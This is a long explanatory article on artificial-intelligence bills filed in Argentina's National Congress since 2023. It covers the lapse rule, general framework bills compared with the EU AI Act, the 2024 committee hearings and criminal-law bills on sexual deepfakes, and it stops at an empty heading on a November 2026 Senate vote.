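# Artificial intelligence bills in Argentina's National Congress since 2023

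## How a bill passes or lapses in Argentina, and the first AI bills of 2023

As of December 2026, Argentina has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023, members of both chambers of its National Congress, the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate, have filed dozens of bills on the subject. Some would set rules for AI across the economy, while others deal with a single use or harm, such as AI-made sexual images, election disinformation or job losses.

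In July 2025, the library of Congress noted numerous AI bills but no specific law with a comprehensive framework, in Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). *Marcos regulatorios de la IA*, by Guilera, Pomares and colleagues (2025), counted 43 AI bills before Congress. Later evidence is indirect, but it suggests there is still no such law. A 2026 bill, Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Presupuestos Mínimos para la Promoción del desarrollo de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), still proposes basic national standards. On 25 November 2026, Sieira's *Diputados impulsan proyecto de "protección laboral" frente a la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported a new job-protection bill from Peronist deputies. The government has its own bill to allow companies run by AI, which the Senate was debating in June 2026 according to Perfil's *El Senado debate la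 nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026), but that is a reform of company law.

### From filing to promulgation

A bill can come from a deputy, a senator, the president or, on some subjects, a citizens' petition. *Funcionamiento parlamentario* (2022), an introductory guide from the Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación, describes the steps that follow. A legislator submits the signed text with a written statement of reasons. Up to 15 deputies may sign one bill, while the Senate sets no limit. The bill receives a file number (*expediente*) such as 1472-D-2023, in which 1472 is the serial number, D stands for Deputies (S for Senate) and 2023 is the year. The Senate's own papers put the letter first, as in S-1747/23.

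The chamber then refers the bill to one or more committees. Each committee must consider it, separately or in a joint sitting, before a floor vote, so a bill referred to more committees is harder to pass. A committee that reaches agreement signs a report (*dictamen*), which is the text that goes to the floor, and dissenting members can sign a minority report. The Chamber of Deputies can take up a bill without a report only with two thirds of the votes cast. The Senate's rules forbid doing so for bills that cost money, including any AI bill that would fund a new public body.

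On the floor, the chamber votes on the bill as a whole and then on its details. Approval by this first chamber is the half-sanction (*media sanción*). If the second chamber approves the same text, the bill goes to the president. If the second chamber amends it, the bill returns to the first, which can accept the changes or insist on its own version. Insisting takes an absolute majority of those present, or two thirds if the second chamber passed its changes by two thirds. Bills on elections and political parties need an absolute majority of all members in each chamber, not just of those present.

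After Congress passes a bill, the president has ten working days to sign or veto it. The bill becomes law if the president signs it or does not act in that time. If the president vetoes it, the bill returns to Congress, which can override the veto with two thirds of the votes in both chambers. Ordinary sessions run from 1 March to 30 November and can be extended. In the extraordinary sessions held between December and February, Congress may deal only with the subjects for which the president convened it.

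### The lapse rule

Most bills in Argentina never reach the president. Under Article 1 of Law 13.640, a bill lapses (*caducidad*) unless one chamber approves it during the parliamentary year in which it entered Congress or the following one. A parliamentary year runs from 1 March to the last day of February. Approval by one chamber within that term adds a year, and in 2009 the presidents of both chambers clarified that such a bill has three years in total. Only a vote of a full chamber, not a committee report, extends the term.

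If the second chamber amends the bill, a separate deadline requires the two chambers to settle the text in the parliamentary year of that vote or in the next. Dirección de Información Parlamentaria's *Normas para la tramitación de asuntos a consideración del Congreso Nacional* sets out the rule and its exceptions. The exceptions are draft codes, treaties and certain money claims against the state, so an ordinary AI bill is not exempt.

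Senator Juan Carlos Romero's bill S-1747/23, for example, entered the Senate on 14 August 2023. Its first parliamentary year ended on 29 February 2024 and its second on 28 February 2025. Neither chamber had approved it by then, so it lapsed after eighteen and a half months. On 5 March 2025, Romero (2025) wrote to the president of the Senate, Victoria Villarruel, to ask for the bill's "reproduction", the formal term for refiling. The refiled bill is S-0071/2025, and its term ends on 28 February 2027.

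A legislator can refile a bill with one letter, but it starts again under a new number. A bill filed on 1 March has two full years, while one filed in the last days of February has barely more than one. The Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación's July 2025 dossier, which is supposed to list only live bills, seems to be out of date. Its Senate list includes the old file, S-1747/23, and omits the new one, S-0071/2025. On a plain reading of Article 1, the old file had lapsed four months earlier.

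### The European model and Argentina's guidelines

The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024, is the benchmark for later Argentine bills. It sorts uses of AI into risk tiers and sets duties according to the tier. The Act bans a short list of uses outright, including social scoring and systems that manipulate people to their harm. The next tier covers high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam grading. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and show that the system conforms to the rules before they sell it. Chatbots and deepfakes are mainly subject to a duty of disclosure. Most other uses, such as spam filters, are largely unregulated. General-purpose models have a separate set of rules.

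Argentina's executive took a softer route in 2023. Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación's *Inteligencia artificial* (2024) lists three measures from that year:

- Disposition 2/23 of the Under-Secretariat for Information Technologies approved "Recommendations for Trustworthy AI".
- Resolution 161/23 of the Agency for Access to Public Information created a programme on transparency and data protection in the use of AI.
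- Administrative Decision 750/23 set up an interministerial round table on AI under the Chief of Cabinet.

These provided guidance and coordination but set no binding rules for companies that build or sell AI. According to the library, harm caused by AI falls under the ordinary rules of the Civil and Commercial Code and consumer law.

### Five general bills

Before 2023, two senators had proposed a federal robotics council (in 2018) and three deputies a federal AI council (in 2019). Vercelli (2024), in *Regulaciones e inteligencias artificiales en Argentina*, surveyed policies and bills from 2018 to the end of 2023 and found that attempts at regulation had increased after the pandemic. Congress received five general AI bills between April and October 2023, then a cluster of criminal-law bills on AI-made sexual images late that year.

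The most detailed outside commentary on these bills comes from DataGénero, an Argentine observatory of data and gender. *En Argentina ¿se busca regular la IA?* (Glasserman Apicella, 2024) reprints nine bills from 2023 and 2024, each with a reference sheet and a comment on its strengths and weaknesses. The comments are one reader's judgement, with no scoring scheme, and were written for an organisation that openly wants AI regulated. The collection is also incomplete, since it leaves out Romero's Senate bill.

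| File number | Entered | Sponsor and party or bloc | Committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1472-D-2023 | 17 April | Jimena Latorre and Facundo Manes, Radical Civic Union | Science and Technology; General Legislation |
| 2505-D-2023 | 8 June | Victoria Morales Gorleri, PRO (centre-right) | Science and Technology; Foreign Affairs; Economy; Budget |
| 3161-D-2023 | 8 August | Pamela Calletti, listed by DataGénero under Encuentro Federal | Science and Technology; General Legislation; Budget |
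| S-1747/23 | 14 August | Juan Carlos Romero, dissident Peronist | Science and Technology |
| 4329-D-2023 | 26 October | Anahí Costa, Unión por la Patria (Peronist) | Science and Technology; General Legislation; Budget |

Latorre and Manes proposed adding three articles to the national science law. Every AI system, at any stage of its life cycle, would go on a register run by the government's Scientific and Technological Cabinet. The enforcement authority (*autoridad de aplicación*), the public body that applies the law, would order a halt to research, development or use when it considered that a system violated the law's ethical principles. The authority would have to prove the harm or threat and allow appeals. Anyone who felt threatened by a system could file a complaint.

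The bill doesn't define AI, so as written, the register covers a student's course project as well as a bank's credit model. The grounds for a halt are just as loose, because one of the principles is that AI may not divide people or set them against each other. Glasserman Apicella approved of the bill's spirit but found the text too short. In her view, it left the enforcement authority to write rules that Congress could have written itself.

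Morales Gorleri's bill, *Marco legal para la regulación del desarrollo y uso* (official text, Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina), is far longer, with 34 articles. It would apply to anyone who develops, researches or uses AI in Argentina, wherever the servers are. It would require an impact assessment before deployment, certification, and entry in a public register that describes each system's algorithms and data. People could ask for an explanation of decisions that affect them. A new Authority for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (ASIA) could carry out inspections, obtain source code, impose fines and ban systems.

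The bill also has four risk levels, from "unacceptable" to "insignificant", but they work differently from the European ones. Each system's level comes from its own risk assessment instead of a list of uses, and even an "unacceptable" risk can lead to either mitigation or prohibition.

Other parts are hard to apply as written. ASIA is "independent" but would answer to whichever authority the president chooses. Developers would have to register twice, under separate articles and with different bodies. Article 21 would require developers, providers and users of AI to carry liability insurance, with no exception for private individuals, so anyone who uses a chatbot would need a policy. Glasserman Apicella welcomed ASIA, the right to an explanation and the ban on discriminatory uses, and called the bill a good starting point. She objected to vague verbs such as "encourage" and to the lack of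 rules on who would sit on ASIA, where she wanted seats for civil society.

On the same day, Morales Gorleri filed an education bill, 2504-D-2023, with two co-signatories. It would have required schools to identify the AI systems they use and obtain informed consent before collecting pupils' data. Glasserman Apicella liked it, but asked how often the promised evaluations would take place and what criteria they would use.

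Calletti proposed much less. Her Federal Council of Artificial Intelligence, which has the same name as the council in the 2019 bill, would bring together one senior science official from each province that joined and one from the city of Buenos Aires. It would promote research, map AI projects, advise public bodies and report yearly to Congress. An ethics committee could give non-binding opinions. The bill would have placed no new duties on anyone who builds or sells AI. Glasserman Apicella judged this bill the most harshly in the DataGénero review, seeing many functions with little policy behind them, and did not believe the council would make AI safer or more transparent.

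Romero's bill, as refiled in 2025, is the closest of the five to the European model. It defines four risk tiers, lists thirteen high-risk uses, including hiring and border control, and bans manipulative systems and social scoring by public authorities. Police could use real-time biometric identification in public places only for narrow purposes, such as finding victims or preventing an attack. Some of this comes from the EU's 2021 draft. The final AI Act extended the ban on social scoring to private actors, but the ban in Romero's refiled bill still covers only public authorities.

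The larger problem is that being on the high-risk list has almost no legal effect. Every public or private body that develops or uses AI must register, and the state must assess the impact of every registered system before its sale or use, whatever its risk tier. A shop's stock-forecasting tool would need a state assessment first, just as a self-driving car would. Romero adopted the EU's categories but left out the lighter rules for low-risk systems, which are a main reason for having categories.

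Costa's bill relies on prohibitions. Article 6 bans AI in seven situations, including military use and any use that creates risks to people's safety or the environment. Point (d) bans AI when it collects personal data, or when someone uses, shares, archives and deletes such data "in a consistent manner". The bill also has principles, a register, audits at the authority's discretion and sanctions that range from a warning to exclusion.

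Taken literally, this would prohibit most of the AI uses the bill sets out to promote. Article 3 limits the law to AI used for national public policy in fields such as health, education and security, so a private bank falls outside it. But a public hospital's diagnostic tool reads patient records, and a tax agency's fraud detector reads tax returns. A ministry's chatbot would break the law once it stored a citizen's identity number. Consent would not make these uses legal, because the article has no exceptions. The second half is stranger, because it would put an agency in breach for archiving and deleting its data consistently. The bill would still allow AI for things like weather forecasts and soil maps.

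This was almost certainly an accident. Under UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which Argentina adopted, data for AI should be collected, used, shared, archived and deleted in ways consistent with international law. Costa's clause lists the same verbs in the same order, but it omits the reference to international law and appears under the heading of prohibitions. A court might well have corrected the clause. Nobody seems to have checked how it would apply to a real system, and Glasserman Apicella, who paraphrased it in her review, welcomed the bill's prohibitions without mentioning the problem.

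Her complaint about Costa's bill was different, and similar to the one she made about Latorre and Manes. She thought the bill had many principles but little content. It let the president designate the enforcement authority, which she thought Congress should create by law, and it did not specify which sanctions applied to which conduct. The same objection applies to Romero's bill, which also lets the president choose the authority and then lets that authority set the penalties.

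Argentine laws usually leave technical detail to a later decree, and there is a case for doing so in a field that changes this fast. But these bills also left the choice of enforcer to the executive, and none set the size of a fine. A president who disliked the law could have kept it from being enforced by delaying the appointment.

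## General framework bills and the committee hearings of 2024 and 2025

The AI bills introduced in the Chamber of Deputies in 2023 went nine to sixteen months without a hearing. In July 2024 the chamber's Science and Technology Committee called its members to a session on 6 August to hear experts' opinions on the pending AI bills. Daniel Gollán, a Peronist and former health minister of Buenos Aires Province, chaired the committee.

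The agenda, Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Citación a Reunión* (2024), lists only seven bills. Five date from 2023, and the other two, from Maximiliano Ferraro and Juan Fernando Brügge, were new general framework bills, which would set rules for AI across sectors. Press counts were much higher, with 18 in El Cronista's *Por qué la falta de regulaciones en Argentina puede bloquear el acceso*, on the committee's opening session, and 19 by October in Convergencia Latina's *AI regulation in Argentina* (2024). The difference probably reflects what each source counted as an AI bill. The agenda omits changes to the penal code, for example. It also predates Silvana Giudici's framework bill by three weeks.

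Under the two-year lapse rule, the five bills from 2023 would expire on 28 February 2025, less than seven months after the first session.

### Privacy, exports and investment

On 6 August, one witness, Carrasco (2024), told the committee in *Reunión sobre Inteligencia Artificial* that AI regulation was not viable until Argentina had an adequate data-protection law. The current law dates from 2000, and Congress had not debated either of two recent bills to replace it. He cited Meta, which had announced that it would train its AI on users' data from 26 June 2024 and that users could object. Carrasco checked and found that users in Argentina had no working way to object. Brazil, which had a newer law, had suspended the practice.

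Carrasco also wanted an impact assessment before any AI system goes into use, because bias is very expensive to remove once a system is trained and running. He doubted that companies should rate their own risks.

According to El Cronista, Fernando Schapasnik, a computer scientist at the Sadosky Foundation, told the deputies that without rules there would be no AI exports, because the EU expects its trading partners to protect personal data adequately. But the European Commission confirmed in January 2024 that Argentina's data protection was adequate, although the country had no AI law. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who sells an AI system in Europe, so Argentine exporters have to comply with it whatever Congress does. A similar Argentine law might make compliance easier, but exporters can sell there without one.

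Pablo Fiuza, president of the software industry's chamber, warned that excessive regulation could hold the industry back, but agreed that some uses in critical sectors needed close study.

On 20 August, Horacio Granero, a lawyer, emeritus professor and head of the AI department at the company Albremática, argued against the European model. In *¿Qué dudas nos plantea la regulación de la inteligencia artificial?*, Granero (2024) argued that Argentina already regulates risk. Article 1757 of the Civil and Commercial Code makes people liable for harm from dangerous activities even if they were not at fault, and a judge decides case by case what is dangerous. He thought adding European-style penalties would discourage investment. He preferred non-binding rules, tax incentives, supervised test environments and a watchdog outside the state, such as an NGO.

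Article 1757 helps victims only after they are harmed, and only if they can trace the harm to its cause. That is difficult because, as Carrasco had already told the committee, an ordinary person would have to be a data scientist to reconstruct how a model reached a decision, and even experts may fail. Granero's watchdog, an NGO, couldn't fine a company or demand its records unless Congress gave it public powers, which would make it the kind of regulator he wanted to avoid.

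The Cámara de Diputados de la Nación published a set of undated slides that recommended a duty to explain automated decisions, third-party audits, and bans on uses such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It also published a submission to the committee that proposed an agreement on much broader questions, including how to distribute the wealth AI produces and how to prevent monopolies.

Outside the hearings, the government was promoting Argentina's lack of AI rules to technology companies. President Javier Milei wanted to make the country the world's fourth AI hub, according to El Cronista's *Milei busca convertir a Argentina en un polo de IA*. His adviser Demian Reidel said that investing there would give technology companies "insurance" against growing regulatory risk in the United States and Europe. On this view, almost any binding framework would make Argentina less attractive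 to those companies.

Business was less united than that suggests. At a meeting of Latin American legislators that Martín Yeza, a PRO deputy, organised in 2024, Microsoft's Marina Bericua said that good regulation can increase adoption. Other executives worried that laws would be obsolete soon after they took effect. (Microsoft can also absorb compliance costs more easily than a small Argentine firm can.)

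Gollán responded in the statement of reasons for his 2025 bill in the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, *Marco Normativo y de Desarrollo de los Sistemas de IA*. He wrote that clear rules would attract good investment and that without state action only multinationals would benefit from AI. He offered no figures, and Reidel's "insurance" was a sales pitch. How much a law would deter anyone depends on what it requires of companies, and the bills differ widely on that.

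### Gollán's consolidated bill

By Gollán's count, the committee held seven meetings in 2024 with more than 60 academics, businesspeople, trade unionists and others. The single text that followed was his own bill, 2130-D-2025. He credited its register of risky systems to Ferraro and its enforcement authority to Brügge. Yeza had proposed the sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can test products before selling them. Pamela Calletti contributed the federal council, Silvana Ginocchio an observatory, and Oscar Agost Carreño a set of changes to existing laws. Gollán also credited Giudici, three of the 2023 bills and Diego Giuliano's rights-based framework, *Marco Regulatoria de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2024).

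The bill at least partly addresses Carrasco's objection by rewriting sections of the data-protection law. For instance, information that a company infers about someone would count as personal data.

But the bill consolidates by adding institutions. Its new Knowledge Management Agency would have a federal council with a member for each province, a board, an executive office, AI committees and the observatory. Only Gollán signed the text, so the other sponsors appear in it only as sources. It is unclear whether any committee ever signed a report on the bill. It will lapse on 28 February 2027 unless one chamber approves it.

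### Four frameworks compared

| File number | Sponsor and party or bloc | Risk levels | Enforcement authority | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0805-D-2024 | Maximiliano Ferraro, Coalición Cívica | None, but a register of "significant risk" systems | New advisory council | None |
| 3003-D-2024 | Juan Fernando Brügge, Encuentro Federal | Four | National Institute of Industrial Technology (INTI) | Fines with a fixed range; suspension, cancellation or ban |
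| 4079-D-2024 | Silvana Giudici, PRO | Three, with no duties attached | None; a council to promote AI | None |
| 2130-D-2025 | Daniel Gollán, Unión por la Patria | Three | New Knowledge Management Agency | Fines, suspension or ban, with amounts left to later rules |

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Bill on algorithmic responsibility and the promotion of robotics*, Ferraro filed his bill on 18 March 2024. The European Parliament had approved the AI Act five days earlier. The bill, Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Responsabilidad Algorítmica y Promoción de la Robótica, Algoritmos Verdes e Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), copies the Act's list of who is covered, including foreign companies whose systems produce results used in Argentina. But it covers far more technology, even statistical analysis and data mining.

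Ferraro drew on European material for the register, which would give special attention to systems that collect facial images from the internet indiscriminately, read emotions at work or in schools, assign people social scores or predict crime from personal profiles. The EU bans most of these practices, with some exceptions, whereas Ferraro would have listed the systems publicly.

His bill's enforcement authority would be a council of eight unpaid members, appointed by the president with the consent of the Chamber of Deputies. The council could request impact assessments, but its recommendations would not be binding. Certification would be compulsory for national public bodies and voluntary for companies, which would get tax benefits for using certified technology. A certificate would also release a system's creators from later liability in court. That is a very large reward for joining a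 voluntary scheme, and people harmed by a certified system would bear the loss. The chamber referred the bill to the General Legislation, Science and Technology, and Budget committees.

Brügge's bill in the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, *Régimen Jurídico Aplicable para el Uso Responsable de la Inteligencia Artificial*, looks much more like the EU's AI Act. It applies to providers, importers, distributors and users. It prohibits harmful manipulation and social scoring. It also prohibits real-time biometric identification, with exceptions that need a judge's order. High-risk uses include education, employment, border control and critical infrastructure. The "medium" risk level covers systems that only prepare or improve human work without influencing a decision. The EU exempts a similar list of systems from its high-risk rules.

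Brügge's bill, like Romero's, uses European categories but lacks the EU's relief for harmless systems. It would require a human-rights impact assessment for every AI project, even a spam filter, with experts and civil society involved and the results open to the public. Low-risk systems, of which the EU requires almost nothing, would also need a complaints procedure and a way for users to report problems.

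Brügge's bill specifies the size of the fine, which every general bill of 2023 had left open. Fines range from 1 to 1,000 Argentinos Oro, an old gold coin that Argentine aviation law still uses as a unit because inflation doesn't erode it. Each coin holds about 7.3 grams of gold, so at 4,000 dollars an ounce the maximum would be around 930,000 dollars. That would be ruinous for a small company but hardly noticeable to a multinational. The EU avoids this problem by tying its maximum fines to a company's turnover.

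He also chose an existing body, INTI, to certify systems and punish violations, so the president could not block the law by failing to name an authority. The bill went to the committees on Science and Technology, General Legislation, and Human Rights and Guarantees.

Giudici and eight co-signatories wanted to promote AI more than restrain it. Their bill, published by the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina in 2024, declares AI development a strategic national interest. It classifies risk as high, moderate or minimal but never uses the classification. It says companies should avoid certain systems, such as those that infer a person's politics or finances from biometric data, but sets no penalty for companies that don't. Developers of generative AI should "tend towards" labelling realistic content, which is a weaker version of a European requirement. A council of ministry representatives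 would meet every three months and report to Congress each year on whether the law needed changes. This bill is the closest of the four to what Granero advised. The Cámara has since received a 2026 bill with the same title and opening articles.

Gollán's bill sets three risk levels: unacceptable, high and limited. In the statement of reasons he credited the EU and UNESCO, but much of the wording comes from Brazilian Senate bill 2338 of 2023, which lists the fourteen high-risk uses in the same order and in nearly the same words. As in Romero's bill, the ban on social scoring covers only public authorities. Police could use live biometric identification for any crime with a maximum sentence above two years, provided they had a specific law and a judge's permission. The EU's threshold is four years, and it applies only to a list of serious crimes.

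Other provisions have no equivalent in the AI Act. Providers and operators of high-risk systems would be liable for harm even without proof of fault, and operators would have to show that they complied with the law's principles. The Civil and Commercial Code would require consent for synthetic video or audio based on a person's image or voice, and the Penal Code would punish AI-made sexual images.

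The bill's articles omit its main safeguard, the requirement described in the statement of reasons that high-risk systems pass audits and obtain certification before use. Under the articles, the agency must regulate high-risk systems and set out the steps for companies that "wish" to certify their products.

### A bank that scores loan applicants

The AI Act and Article 18 of Gollán's bill both list credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI, such as when a bank uses a model to score loan applicants and refuses everyone below a certain score. Brügge's bill doesn't mention credit scoring.

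INTI could still treat the model as high-risk, since Brügge's list includes access to essential services and the EU counts credit as one. Otherwise the model would be low-risk, the category for everything unlisted. It can't be medium-risk, because it influences decisions. On a stricter reading, the model could be banned, because Brügge's ban on social scoring covers any classification of people by their behaviour over time that leads to unfavourable treatment, which describes a credit score quite well. The EU's version applies only when the treatment is unjustified or unrelated to the context in which the data arose, and Brügge dropped that second condition. A court would probably not outlaw credit scoring on this basis, but a bank's lawyers would have to consider the risk.

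If the model is legal, the risk level makes less difference than one would expect, because most duties apply at every level. The bank would have to:

- carry out the public human-rights assessment;
- tell applicants that they are dealing with AI, and make the grounds for each decision available;
- train its staff and be able to suspend the model if it misbehaves;
- inform INTI of its safety mechanisms before using them, and notify applicants of any error that affects their rights.

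An applicant who suffered direct harm from a violation could claim up to 1,000 Argentinos Oro without proving fault. The bank could face a fine on the same scale.

Gollán's bill requires less before launch. The bank would have to carry out an impact assessment only if the agency ordered one during an investigation. The bank would have to tell applicants beforehand what data the model uses and what part humans play in the decision. A rejected applicant could ask for an explanation, including the criteria and, where relevant, their weights. The bank would have to answer free of charge within fifteen days, extendable once by another fifteen. The applicant could then contest the decision and ask for a human review. The model could also appear on the public register of high-risk systems.

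Two clauses would cause trouble for a bank that automates loan decisions. Article 13 forbids AI that discriminates unlawfully or abusively by socioeconomic class, among other grounds, and credit scores follow income closely. The bill allows distinctions with reasonable and legitimate aims, assessed in light of health, equity and other fundamental rights, but it's not clear that a lender's wish to be repaid qualifies. The new data-protection article would also give people a right not to be subject to harmful decisions with legal effects that an AI system makes without meaningful human involvement. If refusing a loan counts as a legal effect, a person at the bank would have to consider each refusal properly, which would remove much of the reason for automating them.

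Ferraro's bill lists credit-history scoring among the systems to be entered in its register, and the council could request an assessment. Under Giudici's bill, a bank that uses such scoring would have to inform its customers and handle their complaints. Neither bill sets a penalty for a bank that fails to comply.

### Senate frameworks and proposals for a special committee

In the Senate, Flavio Fama (2285-S-2024), Martín Doñate (2573-S-2024) and Silvia Sapag (0511-S-2025) also introduced framework bills. Counting Romero's refiled bill, the Senate had at least four, and it had taken no part in Gollán's consolidation.

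Some deputies wanted Congress to study the subject before choosing a text. In July 2024 Mónica Fein and Esteban Paulón proposed a commission within Congress, with members from several sectors, to examine ways of regulating AI. Granero listed the proposal for the committee as 3654-D-2024. A later proposal in the Chamber of Deputies, 2397-D-2025, called for a special AI committee, but its outcome is unclear. Such a committee could gather the bills in one place, though it would not by itself remove their referrals to other committees.

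Legislators and specialists also disagreed about whether a general law was the right tool. El Cronista's *El uso de la IA en el Estado* described opinion as split between general controls and separate rules for each sector, with most people accepting some minimum base of rules. Convergencia Latina divided the bills into those that protect AI businesses and those that protect the public.

Neither division fits the four frameworks very well. Gollán combined tax incentives with liability without fault, and Ferraro combined a public register of dangerous systems with legal immunity for certified developers. Guilera and colleagues at Torcuato Di Tella University used a finer method for the 43 bills they found in 2025. They compared the bills' regulatory features, the conditions for AI development they addressed and the effects of AI they anticipated, and looked for the dominant approaches and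 for subjects no one had addressed.

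## Bills on sexual deepfakes and on AI in elections, 2023 to 2026

Alongside the general frameworks, legislators filed bills that each deal with a single harm. Many concern sexual deepfakes, which are sexual images or videos of a real person made or altered with AI. Some of these also cover AI-made sexual images of children who do not exist. A smaller group, from 2025, concerns fake videos in election campaigns.

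### What existing law covers

Article 128 of the Penal Code punishes anyone who produces, sells, publishes or distributes "any representation" of a person under 18 in explicit sexual activity, or of the minor's genitals for mainly sexual purposes. The penalty is three to six years in prison, or four months to a year for knowing possession. The article doesn't mention AI, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers an image made without abusing a real child.

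In ordinary Spanish, "representation" is broad enough to include a drawing, but criminal courts cannot extend an offence by analogy. If a boy puts a classmate's face on an artificial nude body, his lawyer can argue that the genitals in the picture are not hers. When the child is entirely invented, the defence can argue that no minor is involved.

Argentina's treaty record also supports the defence. When Congress approved the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime in 2017, it opted out of the clause on realistic images of minors because it considered the clause incompatible with the Penal Code. Lospennato (2025), a PRO deputy who wants to amend Article 128, replied that the opt-out rested on an older version of the article, which Congress changed in 2018. That is true, but the 2018 reform, which raised the penalties and made simple possession a crime, left the words "any representation" unchanged.

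In 2025 the criminal appeals court of Zárate-Campana, in Buenos Aires Province, read Article 128 broadly and treated the distribution of AI-made child abuse images as a crime under it. The Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación described the ruling as novel. The ruling weakens the case for a new law, but courts elsewhere in Argentina do not have to follow it, so a judge in Córdoba could acquit someone on the same facts. In September 2025, Aboso (2025) still argued in *El uso de la Inteligencia Artificial (IA) para la generación* that Article 128 had a gap and needed urgent reform.

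If Congress adds AI to Article 128, people accused of earlier conduct can argue that the change shows the old text did not cover AI. Lospennato's first bill (Cámara de Diputados, 2023) partly guards against this argument, because its statement of reasons presents the change as a way to rule out distorted readings of words already in the code.

Article 128 does not protect adults. In October 2023 Congress passed Law 27.736, the Olimpia Law, named after a Mexican campaigner against the sharing of intimate images. Like an earlier version of the text, Cámara de Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Olimpia* (2022), it amends the 2009 law on violence against women to cover the digital world. The enacted law includes the sharing of intimate material without consent, whether "real or edited", and lets judges order platforms to take it down. But it creates no crime and protects only women.

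*Privacidad bajo amenaza digital* (Addati, 2025) contrasts this gap with the United States' Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, without consent.

### The criminal-law bills compared

| File number | Refiled as | Sponsor and party or bloc | Law it would change | People protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4410-D-2023 | 3684-D-2025 | Gerardo Milman, PRO | Olimpia Law | Women |
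| 4411-D-2023 | – | Gerardo Milman, PRO | Article 128 | Children |
| 4436-D-2023 | 0027-D-2025 | Silvia Lospennato, PRO | Article 128 | Children, real or invented |
| 2469-S-2023 | 0070-S-2025 | Juan Carlos Romero, dissident Peronist | Article 128 | Children |
| 3955-D-2024 | Apparently, in 2026 | Juan Fernando Brügge, Encuentro Federal | Penal Code, new Article 139 ter | Anyone, including companies |
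| 5327-D-2024 | – | Gabriel Bornoroni and others, La Libertad Avanza | Penal Code, new Article 128 bis | Children in altered images |
| 7225-D-2024 | – | Eugenia Alianiello, Unión por la Patria | Penal Code, new Articles 128 bis and 131 bis | Children |
| 2300-D-2025 | – | Manuel Ignacio Aguirre, Radical Civic Union | Separate law on manipulated images | Anyone |

The bills on children differ most on whether a real child must be involved. Lospennato's bill covers AI images, realistic or not, that show no particular child. *Producción o distribución de fotografías o videos de abuso infantil* (Cámara de Diputados, 2024), the bill from President Milei's party, La Libertad Avanza, is narrower. It requires the image to involve pictures of real people, with genitals added or the minor's image changed for sexual purposes, so it seems not to cover a wholly invented child.

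The ruling party's bill sets a sentence of two to six years for producing or distributing such images, while the minimum under Article 128 is three. If the Zárate-Campana court was right that Article 128 already covers these images, the bill would lower the minimum sentence for using AI. People already facing trial could ask for the lighter sentencing range, because Argentine criminal law applies a more lenient new law to past conduct.

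Other deputies went further than Lospennato. A 2024 bill in the Cámara de Diputados would extend Article 128 to "real or simulated" depictions. Gabriela Brouwer de Koning's *Ley para la penalización de representaciones sexuales ficticias de menores* (2025) explicitly includes drawings and animations and keeps the three-to-six-year penalty. *Modificación del Artículo 128 del Código Penal Argentino* (2025) would punish distributors with three to eight years in prison, and the person depicted would only have to look under 18.

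Sexual images of invented children show no real child, so the argument for punishing them must rest on other harms. Lucas Moyano, a prosecutor in Buenos Aires Province, argued that such material can normalise paedophilia, increase the risk of abuse and cause psychological harm to real victims. Researchers disagree about whether it increases abuse. A more practical argument is that realistic fakes waste investigators' time on children who don't exist and let abusers pass off real photographs as AI-generated.

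Neither argument works well for a cartoon that nobody could mistake for a photograph. Article 19 of the Constitution protects private conduct that harms no one else, and in 2009 the Supreme Court relied on it to strike down punishment for possessing small amounts of marijuana for personal use. Someone prosecuted for keeping a drawing at home would have a similar defence. A bill limited to realistic images, or to images of identifiable children, would be easier to defend in court.

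*Sanción de la violencia sexual digital* (Cámara de Diputados, 2025) would add female breasts to what Article 128 covers and also address extortion. The addition may be the most useful change, though it has little to do with AI. Article 128 now mentions genitals and explicit sexual activity, so a fake topless picture of a 15-year-old may not qualify even if AI images count.

### Images of adults

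Milman's bill would add the use of AI to the Olimpia Law, but it would change little because the law already covers edited images. It also would not make the conduct a crime. The chamber sent the bill to the Penal Legislation committee in 2023, and the new version to the committees on Women and Diversity and on Communications in 2025. Aguirre's bill covers nudity and "defamatory contexts", and went to the committees on Constitutional Affairs, Human Rights and Science.

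Brügge's bill is the harshest. It sets four to eight years in prison for using AI, without consent, to make realistic fakes, sexual or not, that harm a person's or a company's activities (Cámara de Diputados, 2024). As written, making a fake video that hurt a company's business would carry a longer sentence than distributing a recording of real child abuse. Argentine courts can suspend a first sentence only if it is three years or less, so even a first offender would go to prison. A 2026 bill opens the same way and sets the same penalty (Cámara de Diputados, 2026).

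Daniel Gollán's general framework bill in the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación also covers sexual deepfakes. It defines "synthetic pornography" as AI-made images or videos with partial nudity, full nudity or explicit sexual material. The definition doesn't require a real person, a lack of consent or a sexual purpose, so it would include an AI-made picture of a nude Greek statue. Any sensible limit would have to come from the wording of the offence.

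More bills followed in 2026. Cámara de Diputados' *Protección integral contra la violencia digital y los deepfakes* (2026) would define digital violence as something that can affect anyone, not only women. Cámara de Diputados' *Ley de protección de derechos frente a contenidos sintéticos* covers non-consensual or abusive synthetic content of any kind. In June, Jimena López, a Peronist deputy, proposed heavier penalties for AI-altered sexual material involving minors, according to Primera Fuente's *Proponen agravar penas por material sexual manipulado con IA* (2026). She cited the Zárate-Campana ruling and a report that users of X had generated a sexualised image every 41 seconds.

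Another bill in the Cámara de Diputados (2026) would rewrite Article 128 and add six months to two years in prison for certain harms caused by altering someone's image or voice with AI. It seems to be the broad reform of the Penal and Civil Codes that iProfesional's *Un proyecto incorpora cambios al Código Penal y Código Civil* (2026) described in August, with heavier penalties when someone uses AI to deceive, threaten or harass.

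### The Senate vote of November 2026

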